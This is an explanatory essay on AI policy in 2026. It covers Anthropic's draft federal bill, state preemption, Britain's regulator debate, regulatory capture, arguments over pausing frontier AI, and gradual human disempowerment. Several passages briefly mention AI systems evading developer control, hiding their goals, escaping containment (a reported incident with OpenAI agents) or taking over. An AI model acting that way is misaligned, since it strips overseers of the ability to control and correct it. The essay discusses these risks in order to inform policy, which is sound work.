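On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and *imminent* risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) lists three qualifying causes: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the results.

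The draft is weaker than Amodei's June proposal in at least two ways. He wanted the government to block models that failed to meet high safety standards, and such a failure is much easier to prove than the imminent disaster the draft requires. California's law uses the same casualty and damage figures as the draft, but its definition requires only a "foreseeable and material" risk. The word "imminent" could make the blocking power almost useless against a model that was hiding its goals, because officials would have to prove that it was about to act. The reported grounds for blocking a model also leave out automated AI research, which Amodei listed in June and in September made his main reason for a slowdown.

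*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim argues it might even make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today, if courts read the new, narrow power as replacing broader powers the government already has.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned the company's existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices. He said it did not include everything the company wanted, because its ideas on pacing were too new. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that lawmakers take a company's draft as a statement of what it is asking for. This objection seems right, since Congress is more likely to weaken a bill that an AI company has drafted than to strengthen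 it.

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

### Should federal law override state law?

Several of the federal proposals would also pre-empt some state AI laws, meaning states could no longer enforce them. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft would also override state laws, and Anthropic's would do so at least in part. After safety advocates complained, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The White House has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress, by threatening lawsuits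 and cuts to broadband funding.

The case for a single federal law is that catastrophic risks cross state borders, that fifty sets of rules would waste effort companies could spend on safety, and that three states shouldn't decide AI policy for the whole country. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says those states have already created "essentially a national framework".

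So far the laws conflict very little. New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions, often word for word, and a company that meets the shortest deadline meets the others. All three laws also let their state accept a federal standard for incident reports in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. In Illinois, the federal rules must also require independent audits. A strong law from Congress could therefore remove much of the duplication without pre-empting the state laws.

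Pre-emption would matter most if the federal law were weak. A federal maximum, unlike a federal minimum, would stop states from adding stronger rules. If Congress had made California's disclosure rules the maximum in 2025, Illinois could not have required audits in 2026. Three years is also a long time to stop states from experimenting, given that Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

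### Britain's argument over a regulator

British regulators are in much the same position as officials in the three American states. They cannot test an AI system before its release or block it if the risk is unacceptable, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The government's AI Security Institute tests models only when companies agree, and most existing laws apply to organisations that use AI, not to the companies that design it.

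The committee, chaired by Alex Sobel, wants a single independent regulator that can set codes of practice and punish violations. Some uses of AI would be illegal, and systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval in advance. The committee also wants people to know when AI is involved in decisions about them and to be able to challenge the result. It argues that a "human in the loop" is not enough if that person cannot meaningfully influence the decision. Its plan therefore does more for human influence than the American laws do.

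A single regulator could build expertise that Britain now spreads across many agencies, and companies could not choose the most lenient agency. It would still need help from those agencies, because judging a medical system requires different knowledge from judging a hiring tool. If the single regulator became too close to the industry, no other regulator could easily make up for that.

The British government is in no hurry to legislate on AI. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that superintelligence was already effectively banned, because Britain lacked the data centres to build it and British copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law.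 Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without permission, but a developer that buys licences can train any model. Copyright law was not designed to control dangerous capabilities, and it would not restrict a model trained abroad.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator or the law that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. Critics of AI regulation often accuse the leading companies of seeking strict rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. Axios expected Amodei's June proposals to prompt that accusation.

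The state laws are poor evidence that regulation keeps new companies out of the market. Most of their duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a new company can grow quite large before it has to publish a framework or hire an auditor. Licensing would be a more serious barrier, because a company might have to prove a model safe before earning anything from it.

There is better evidence that lobbying has weakened the rules. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee describes how legislators narrowed SB 53 to answer its opponents. They dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. A state department now recommends updates once a year, and the legislature decides whether to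 adopt them. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that New York's attorney general could originally have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final limits are $1 million and $3 million.

When he signed the Illinois law, Pritzker said that many in Washington are "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", according to Capitol News Illinois. Leaving AI unregulated doesn't avoid capture, because companies can lobby to prevent rules as well as to shape them.

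Lawmakers can at least make regulatory capture harder. New York and Illinois charge the largest developers for the cost of running the law, so the regulator does not depend on voluntary payments from the industry. Illinois still lets each company choose and pay its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The state could fix this by choosing the auditors itself and adding their fees to the charge developers already pay.

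## The case against a pause

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI models to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think people and organisations will set the pace of that change, because somebody has to build products around each new ability, reorganise work to use it and satisfy regulators. Most people who want a pause assume that the danger depends on how fast models improve, which Kapoor and his colleagues think leaves out most of what determines AI's effects. Their view grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that compared AI to electricity and the internet.

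Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI executives who promise a century of progress in a few years make the same mistake as the critics who want to stop them. Both treat superintelligence as so powerful that institutions hardly matter. A third group makes the opposite mistake by trying to protect existing institutions from any disruption, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

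In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years. Rather than pause AI development, Kapoor and colleagues want to find out whether regulators could safely speed up testing, perhaps by doing part of it in computer simulations. A pause would not help shorten the trials, and neither would a more capable model on its own.

Some critics of a pause accept that slowing AI development can provide valuable time. They object to making it the main defence, because institutions need reform and society needs to become more resilient whatever AI companies do.

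### What resilience means

Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from criminals, who can use a new model the day they get it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They propose resilience as the answer, defining it as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

Their main example is the early internet. Worms spread across networks and caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. Governments did not restrict access to computers in response. Software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their code automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Some of the testing tools were far better than any human at finding flaws. Attackers could download them too, but defenders gained more because they had deeper access to their own systems.

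Hospitals, schools, power grids and small public agencies often can't afford such defences. Kapoor and Narayanan want trusted experts to use AI to attack these systems, so that the flaws can be fixed before criminals find them. Against biological weapons, they want suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA, governments to track dangerous materials, and experts to test whether AI can help them make dangerous compounds. These measures would also work against attackers without AI.

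Restrictions on models become less effective over time. Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She calls this interval an adaptation buffer and would use it to build defences. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are a few months behind the best ones. If a breakthrough made training much cheaper, a country that had relied on restrictions alone would have no other defence.

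Resilience may also make the race less important. RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* argues that countries which handle accidents and misuse well could end up ahead of those that developed AI first, because small advantages in resilience compound.

Governments have done little to build the resilience this argument relies on. Kapoor and Narayanan admit this, and blame the number of people in the American system who can block a decision. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, found that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, argue that society has lost its ability to absorb technological shocks, and that destructive uses of a technology are easier to find than constructive ones. If they are right, a pause might give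 resilience time to work.

Resilience also works much better against misuse than against loss of control. Secure software and DNA screening would make an AI takeover harder, but a defence that relies on recovering afterwards can't work against extinction. Kapoor and Narayanan's case is therefore strong against a ban meant to keep existing abilities from criminals, but much weaker against a halt meant to stop anyone from building a system that could take over.

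### Delay costs lives

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence is therefore more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who takes the risks of superintelligence seriously and helped bring them to public attention.

His basic model has four premises:

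- People alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they live for another 1,400 years on average.
- If it goes badly, everyone dies.
- The chance of disaster falls by a fixed percentage each year that the launch is delayed.
- Only people alive today count, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

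If the only options are launching now and never launching, the answer depends almost entirely on the first premise. A launch with probability x of killing everyone gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if x is below about 97%.

Suppose the risk of an AI disaster at launch is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. A year's delay cuts it to 18%, which saves 2 people in 100. But 2.5 people in 100 die of other causes during that year, and 2 of them would have survived the launch. The gain and the loss almost cancel out, so the best delay before launch is only about eight months.

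More generally, people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. (If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g).) The table combines best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with the risk that would remain, according to this formula, when waiting stopped being worthwhile.

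| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Stop waiting when risk reaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

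Long delays make sense only if the risk starts high and falls fairly slowly. If it falls quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls, people die during the wait for little reduction in risk. A 10% risk, which supporters of a halt consider intolerable, justifies no delay if it falls by a tenth each year and a delay of about 19 months if it halves each year.

The last column is harder to accept. If safety research cut the risk by only 1% a year, then under Bostrom's model, people should launch a system with a 69% chance of killing everyone.

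Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study a highly capable system directly. He therefore suggests building one quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The halt treaty would stop companies much earlier. Bostrom's plan works only if developers can contain the finished system while they study it, and OpenAI failed to contain its agents in the Hugging Face incident.

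### Whose lives count?

The best delay depends more on the premises than on the arithmetic. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the best delay in the 20% example would be about 11 years instead of 8 months.

In comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objects that people also care about their children's happiness, the world's survival, and living in a world they understand. Even one such preference can change the result. If people valued humanity's survival as much as 1,400 years of their own lives, the best delay in the same example would be about 7 years. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

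Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view the whole truth, but thinks it deserves study as part of a more plausible view. He also says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. This is a fair defence of the paper, but it also means the table isn't a policy recommendation.

Another commenter thought the model left out outcomes worse than extinction, such as powerful people aligning AI to themselves and ruling everyone else indefinitely. The model counts a launch as either a success or extinction, so it can't distinguish a long life with a say in public affairs from a long life without one. Its results therefore apply to survival and hardly at all to human influence.

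A pause could also delay economic gains. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. If AI raised growth from 2% to 5% a year, a ten-year delay would leave the economy about a quarter smaller at the end of the decade than it could have been. That would hurt poor people most, but a country can recover from slow growth. A halt that let people keep using existing models would preserve some of the gains.

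### Would a pause ever end?

Delay does far more harm if it becomes permanent. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that rapid progress depends on a surge of investment that would be very hard to restart. A pause would frighten investors, and AI would then advance only as fast as chips improved. The pseudonymous writer considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

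Bostrom suggests that a pause could also drag on because, at any given time, most people with influence over the decision are neither very old nor very ill, so it suits them to wait. By the time they are old, younger people would have replaced them and would have the same reason to wait.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks an extremely long stop is unlikely, because people probably won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares worrying about such a stop to refusing water while on fire for fear of never getting warm again. She also thinks the harm from regulating too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating too little.

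Grace seems right about a pause by one company or country, which would face constant pressure from competitors. Her reply is weaker against the draft halt treaty, which would let either the United States or China block an end to the restrictions.

### Power for the enforcers

At a panel in November, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training. The technology entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

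Kapoor and Narayanan develop this objection further. They say AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, the basic techniques are widely known, and foreign governments can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would therefore have to keep adding restrictions. It might start with export controls, then restrict downloadable models, then license each release, and perhaps stop researchers from moving abroad. The next powerful digital technology would raise the same demands. They ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop.

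Governments have given up some of the powers they gained as technology advanced and kept others. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But the FBI's surveillance powers, which grew after terrorists began using dynamite, have lasted.

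Krueger (2026) answers in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that governments can stop AI by targeting the chips. Officials would watch a few manufacturers and large data centres instead of everyone with a computer. The chips needed for frontier training are a physical bottleneck of the kind Kapoor and Narayanan say is missing. They are right that this bottleneck does little to stop an existing ability from spreading. But pausing more capable models needs much less surveillance than trying to recall existing ones.

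The bottleneck will ease as training methods improve. A short pause could therefore be enforced with fairly limited powers, but one that lasted decades would probably require the intrusive powers that Hodak fears. Unrestricted development could also concentrate power in whichever company or government reached superintelligence first. Supporters of a pause can reasonably ask critics to compare the two dangers, but they still need to say what limits they would place on the enforcers.

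### Rivals and hidden projects

Amodei's November essay opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Panelists in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* worried about the risks, but they too saw competition between companies, and between the United States and China, as a serious obstacle to slowing down. They preferred independent testing, transparency and public oversight.

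The argument works only if rivals are likely to continue while others pause, and if letting them win is worse than the risk of racing them. The second condition depends on whether developers can control a superintelligence. If they can, it matters enormously who owns it, and giving up the lead could be a terrible mistake. Otherwise, it hardly matters who builds it.

Some supporters of a pause accept the first premise and allow for it in their plans. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) responds to Scott Alexander's post against pausing alone. Irving proposes that one company stop its research on new capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. The company would lose some time but not its whole business. Irving admits that such a promise is awkward to keep, since executives would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether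 others were following.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, similarly suggests that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan weakens the objection that a pause would let China win, but if negotiations failed, the pause could last only about as long as the American lead.

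Bostrom warns that a pause could also shift AI development from civilian companies to the military if it exempted national security work. Development would then continue with less public scrutiny, more emphasis on weapons, and perhaps worse safety work. Such a pause might well be worse than none for both human survival and human influence.

### Any pause, or a badly designed one?

Many of these objections are about how a pause is designed. Bostrom compares three kinds of pause and finds that fixing one fault tends to make another worse.

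| Kind of pause | Main advantage | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The leading company uses up its lead | It ends when a competitor catches up, and needs no new state powers | The lead may be only a few months |
| One government imposes a moratorium | It can last longer | Bureaucracy, a military exemption, or restrictions that outlast their purpose |
| Countries agree on a ban | Good verification could rule out military exemptions | The ban could become permanent, or its enforcement totalitarian |

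Governments could reduce several other dangers on his list by choosing the rules and their timing carefully. A pause that comes too early looks pointless and makes people less willing to accept another. Vague rules can produce paperwork that slows useful products without reducing the real risks. If chips accumulate during a pause, AI progress may be extremely fast afterwards.

Other objections apply even to a perfect pause. People who could have been cured will die, and the world will wait longer for AI that might protect it from other dangers, such as new diseases. These harms are decisive only for someone who thinks the risk from AI is already low or that extra time would hardly reduce it. A government could also pause frontier training and secure its hospitals at the same time, so the resilience argument is not an objection to every pause.

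### What would change people's minds?

Kapoor and colleagues plan to test repeatedly whether AI agents can do open-ended research, where success is hard to check automatically. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If agents began to produce research that experts accepted, the case for expecting gradual change would be much weaker. These first results don't contradict Amodei's account of recursive self-improvement, because AI can greatly speed up coding and experiments without being able to run a whole research project.

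*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a way to assess how vulnerable a country is to AI risks and how well it could cope. If such assessments showed the defenses of power grids and hospitals falling further behind attackers, it would be hard to argue that resilience can replace restrictions.

In one version of Bostrom's model, developers launch early if a system keeps passing safety tests and wait longer if it keeps failing, though the tests he assumes usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. He would also favour a longer delay if ordinary medicine found a way to slow ageing, because fewer people would die during the wait. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but his promise doesn't include a test for deciding this.

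Lifland wants a long slowdown mainly because he expects alignment to take many more years. He would accept a shorter one if alignment research progressed faster, particularly if researchers could predict how a more capable model would behave before they trained it. If China clearly refused to negotiate, he would no longer support continuing the pause, but his view of the danger would not change.

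## Protecting human influence directly

Some researchers think that human influence needs its own policies, whatever governments decide about a pause. Even if governments halted the training of new models and every existing model did exactly what its owner wanted, a company could still replace its staff with those models, and a ministry could still let them decide who gets a permit. The halt treaty leaves existing AI in use, and the American safety laws deal with deaths and property damage, so neither gives anyone a reason to keep people involved.

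Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for this view in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two ways people influence economies, states and cultures. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also influence these systems without trying, because the systems can't run without people. For example, an employer who treats workers badly enough will lose them.

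AI weakens this second kind of influence first, by doing the work that made people necessary. It could similarly weaken a limit on which beliefs spread through a culture. Beliefs that made people unproductive used to hold back the groups that adopted them, which kept the worst ones from spreading far. If AI does the work, such beliefs can spread even while they ruin the people who hold them.

Competition then puts anyone who keeps people involved at a disadvantage. 80,000 Hours describes how this might begin, with a financial firm whose AI trades better than its competitors' staff, or politicians who win elections with the help of AI advisers. The first users gain power, so others copy them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with colleagues who work with AI before they compete with AI working alone. If these teams of people and AI win because they are faster, their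 output will replace other people's work even where it reflects human values less well. Individual virtue won't help much because, as *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* (2026) points out, people can act on values that put them at a disadvantage only when competition is not too intense.

In the last step, people who lose influence in one system become less able to resist losing it in the others. People without wages have less money for political campaigns, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies is less likely to regulate them. Normally people use one system to repair another, such as by voting for redistribution when the economy fails them. Kulveit and his co-authors warn that this only shifts the burden, because if everyone lived on state payments, people would depend on the state more than ever just as they were losing influence over it.

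This last step has the least evidence. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts with culture, because culture forms the values people use to govern everything else. It says recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the source it cites is from 2014, too early to have measured much of that. Systems in good shape might also keep each other that way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause would interrupt that progress, though perhaps not before existing AI had replaced many people.

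### A government that no longer needs its people

Suppose a democratic government gets half its revenue from taxes on wages. Over fifteen years, AI replaces most workers, and the government taxes AI companies instead. Its budget may even grow. But a general strike would now cost it almost nothing, and three AI companies could take away most of its revenue by moving abroad. Spending on schools would also no longer pay for itself through the taxes students later pay on their wages.

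The government also automates its offices. Human officials can leak a document, object to an order or resign, so a minister who wants something outrageous has to find enough people willing to do it. AI systems that follow instructions remove this obstacle. The minister also comes to depend on these systems, because the remaining staff may not understand them well enough to change how a service runs. If AI both drafts and interprets the laws, citizens have to ask an AI what their rights are.

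Soldiers and police matter most in a crisis. Rulers have fallen because troops refused to fire on a crowd, but a ruler with a fleet of drones that follow every order would not face that risk.

Elections continue throughout, and a ruling party that loses one may well leave office peacefully. If it refuses, its opponents can't shut down the economy, and no officials or soldiers can switch to their side.

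Parliament could have kept people in these jobs, but the disadvantage of doing so would have grown every year as AI improved. If a hostile neighbour automated its army, a government whose officers took minutes to make decisions that AI made in a second might feel that it had to do the same.

*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes Robodebt, an automated Australian system that sent debt notices to welfare recipients, as an early version of this problem. Officials presumed that the notices were correct, so recipients had to prove otherwise, and many couldn't. The complaints would have overwhelmed an office that worked by hand, but the automated scheme continued until the injustice was large enough to lead to a Royal Commission, a public inquiry. Automation can evidently cut leaders off from the effects of their policies. But the software only did a simple calculation, and people chose to keep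 using it and eventually stopped it.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue more narrowly that AI will give governments and companies less financial reason to invest in people. They compare this to the resource curse, economists' term for the pattern that countries rich in oil or minerals often have poorer people and worse governments than countries with more varied economies. One cause is that rulers who live on oil revenue gain little by educating people or helping them prosper. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger with AI, because oil runs out and its producers still need some human workers.

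Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's, and mining supplies about a third of the Democratic Republic of Congo's. If other governments came to depend on AI for revenue as these depend on oil and mining, Drago and Laine would conclude that the intelligence curse was taking hold.

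The same figures show that the source of a government's revenue determines very little by itself about how well its people live. Norway and Congo depend on resources to about the same extent, but Norway has a national fund worth more than $300,000 per person, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are even more alike. Each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had one autocrat in power throughout. Yet between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

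Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to having a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. They explain Oman's success using the work of political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think that autocrats share their wealth when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that a government with AI surveillance and armed drones would have much to fear from one. That leaves Norway's approach, which works only if good institutions come first.

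*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also argues that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after people. It says that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

Drago and Laine oppose a pause because they think any authority strong enough to enforce one would escape people's control. They would rather fund defences against AI-assisted attacks, so that a disaster doesn't give governments a reason to lock the technology down. They also want companies to build tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, which would keep people economically necessary for longer.

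A slowdown would gain that time more directly. In April 2025, Drago and Laine expected people to stay competitive for at least a few years, partly because on the trend at the time AI would need almost seven more years to complete month-long programming tasks reliably. That looks optimistic now that AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. Greenblatt, in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse"* (2025), doubts that better tools for workers would help much, because businesses already have huge incentives to build them and the same tools speed up AI development. Drago and Laine accept that such tools can't keep people necessary forever.

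### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and his co-authors want researchers to measure how much influence people and AI each have, so that governments notice a decline while they can still reverse it. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND study by Moon and Boudreaux (2026), suggests a way to do this. Their method is to find decisive groups, whose members can settle a question if they all agree, whatever everyone else wants, and then measure how small such groups can be, who belongs to them and how the power to decide is spread among them.

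For example, in a committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three members can decide the outcome, and there are ten possible trios. The table shows how the makeup of those trios changes as AI systems take over seats.

| Seats held by AI | Trios with only people | Mixed trios | Trios with only AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
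| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, the three people can still pass anything they agree on, but with three AI members, the people can pass nothing unless an AI votes for it. Someone who counted only seats would miss this loss of power, because each change adds just one AI member.

Moon and Boudreaux describe the process as ending with a single smallest group that decides everything. A human dictator would also fit that description, so the group's membership matters as well as its size.

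They also consider a harder case, in which an AI system chooses which proposals reach a committee of five people. The first row of the table still applies, although the people have lost much of their influence. Formal titles can also make an AI system seem more powerful than it is. One of Kulveit's co-authors notes in *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, a collection of warning signs, that Albania has appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister. Diella was previously a chatbot that helped citizens use online services, and the title alone doesn't give it much power.

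A measure of influence also has to show whether a loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to check regularly whether they could take decisions back from AI. To be able to do that, organisations need to keep people who know how to make those decisions.

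Competition would hardly discourage companies from measuring their staff's influence, since measuring is cheap. But keeping people in reserve costs money that competitors can save. A company that reports that its staff no longer control its decisions also invites regulation, so it has a reason to choose a measure that overstates their control.

### Limiting AI's role and reserving jobs for people

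Governments could require human oversight of important decisions, tax AI revenue to make replacing people less profitable, or reserve some roles for people. Moon and Boudreaux suggest a minimum human presence in decision-making groups in democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. For the committee of five, the law might require the votes of two people to pass any proposal, however many AI members support it.

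Drago and Laine would ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on company boards and holding executive posts. They admit this sounds silly now, but they want the principle in law before companies are tempted to delegate those roles to AI.

Companies and officials could easily obey such rules in form only. An official who has to approve 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If the AI is usually right, the official has to justify a refusal but not an approval, and soon approves by habit. A human director could vote as the company's AI advises for the same reason. Competition makes this worse, because a company whose reviewers check everything will be slower than one whose reviewers simply approve.

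Kulveit and his co-authors regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. Keeping people involved costs more as AI improves, and a country that drops the limits gains an advantage over countries that keep them.

That pressure is stronger in some institutions than in others. A country's courts don't compete with foreign courts for cases the way its factories compete for customers. A country could probably reserve judgeships, jury seats and seats in parliament for people for decades and tolerate the drawbacks. Military roles would be much harder to reserve because armies have to keep up with foreign armies, and those roles would matter most if a government turned against its people.

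In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) objects to limits of this kind if there is strong evidence that AI is deeply aligned. Davidson argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and compares keeping them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. AI may indeed make better decisions, but if people gave up the roles and the evidence turned out to be wrong, they might not get them back.

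### Strengthening democratic control

If AI does most of the state's work, people can still try to control the politicians who direct it. Drago and Laine recommend campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, and faster courts and legislatures, since a president with AI could otherwise act long before a judge ruled. AI could also help politicians learn in detail what thousands of voters think, and help voters find out which companies had lobbied for a change to a bill.

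*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns that governments may introduce AI systems in an emergency and never remove them. It proposes sunset clauses, which end a power automatically on a set date, and independent boards that can withdraw permission for a system. Governments would also have to report publicly on how they use AI.

Unlike reserved jobs, these reforms don't require anyone to do work that AI would do better. A parliament can control an automated ministry as long as the ministry obeys it.

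But the reforms can also weaken over time. Parliament can renew an emergency power every time it expires, particularly if a rival country has no such restraints. Members who lack the time to read what an automated ministry produces will ask an AI to summarise it. AI companies that pay most of the taxes will have more money for lobbying than anyone else, and more power to threaten a government that displeases them.

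### An AI for every person

Greenblatt thinks the problem would be mostly solved if everyone had a capable AI that reliably worked for them. The AI could invest a person's savings, and it could warn shareholders when they were losing control of a company and voters when they were about to lose control of their government. People would need it early, while they still had savings and votes to use.

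To make this possible, Greenblatt would require AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models in depth. Other companies could then compete to offer versions more loyal to the user, without anyone having to publish the weights. A separate safeguard would block help with biological weapons.

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, agrees that representatives would help but doubts they would be enough, because companies and governments would have them too. Today a person can sometimes outsmart a large company, since both rely on human brains. A citizen with a cheap AI would probably lose a negotiation with a company that could afford the best one.

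Giving everyone equal AI might not solve this. A company can give a thousand AI systems the same goal and let them share everything they know, while AI systems representing a thousand citizens would first have to agree with each other, because the citizens want different things. Kulveit concludes that people also need a state committed to empowering its citizens, but the state is one of the institutions people are expected to lose influence over.

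Commenters on Greenblatt's proposal raised two more problems. A government could require every representative to put obeying the law first, and then rewrite the law. Also, if robots do a labourer's work better and the labourer owns nothing, even a brilliant representative has little to bargain with apart from the labourer's vote.

One commenter on Kulveit's post suggested that the government assign each citizen an equally powerful AI and let them debate in a parliament as large as the population. That would prevent rich people from buying better representation inside the parliament, though not outside it.

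### Would aligned AI leave people in control?

Davidson gives the fullest version of the main objection to Kulveit's argument, which is that people who lose their jobs don't automatically lose their property. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and aligned AI can invest it for them. Their spending would decide what companies produce, including films and news. The few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the American and Chinese governments could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. *How to Count AIs* (2026), on the legal liability of AI agents, similarly argues that voters will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI.

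Davidson accepts that most people might lose their influence to a small elite, but objects to the further claim that the elite would lose its influence too. Davidson guesses that if alignment is solved, the elite losing its influence is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied in the comments that formal power often stops being real power. Britain collects taxes in the name of the king, who once had much say over the money but now has almost none. Property likewise has value only as long as a state enforces the owner's rights. Kulveit also expects a ministry's AI to serve the ministry as an institution, so that the minister ends up approving whatever the AI proposes.

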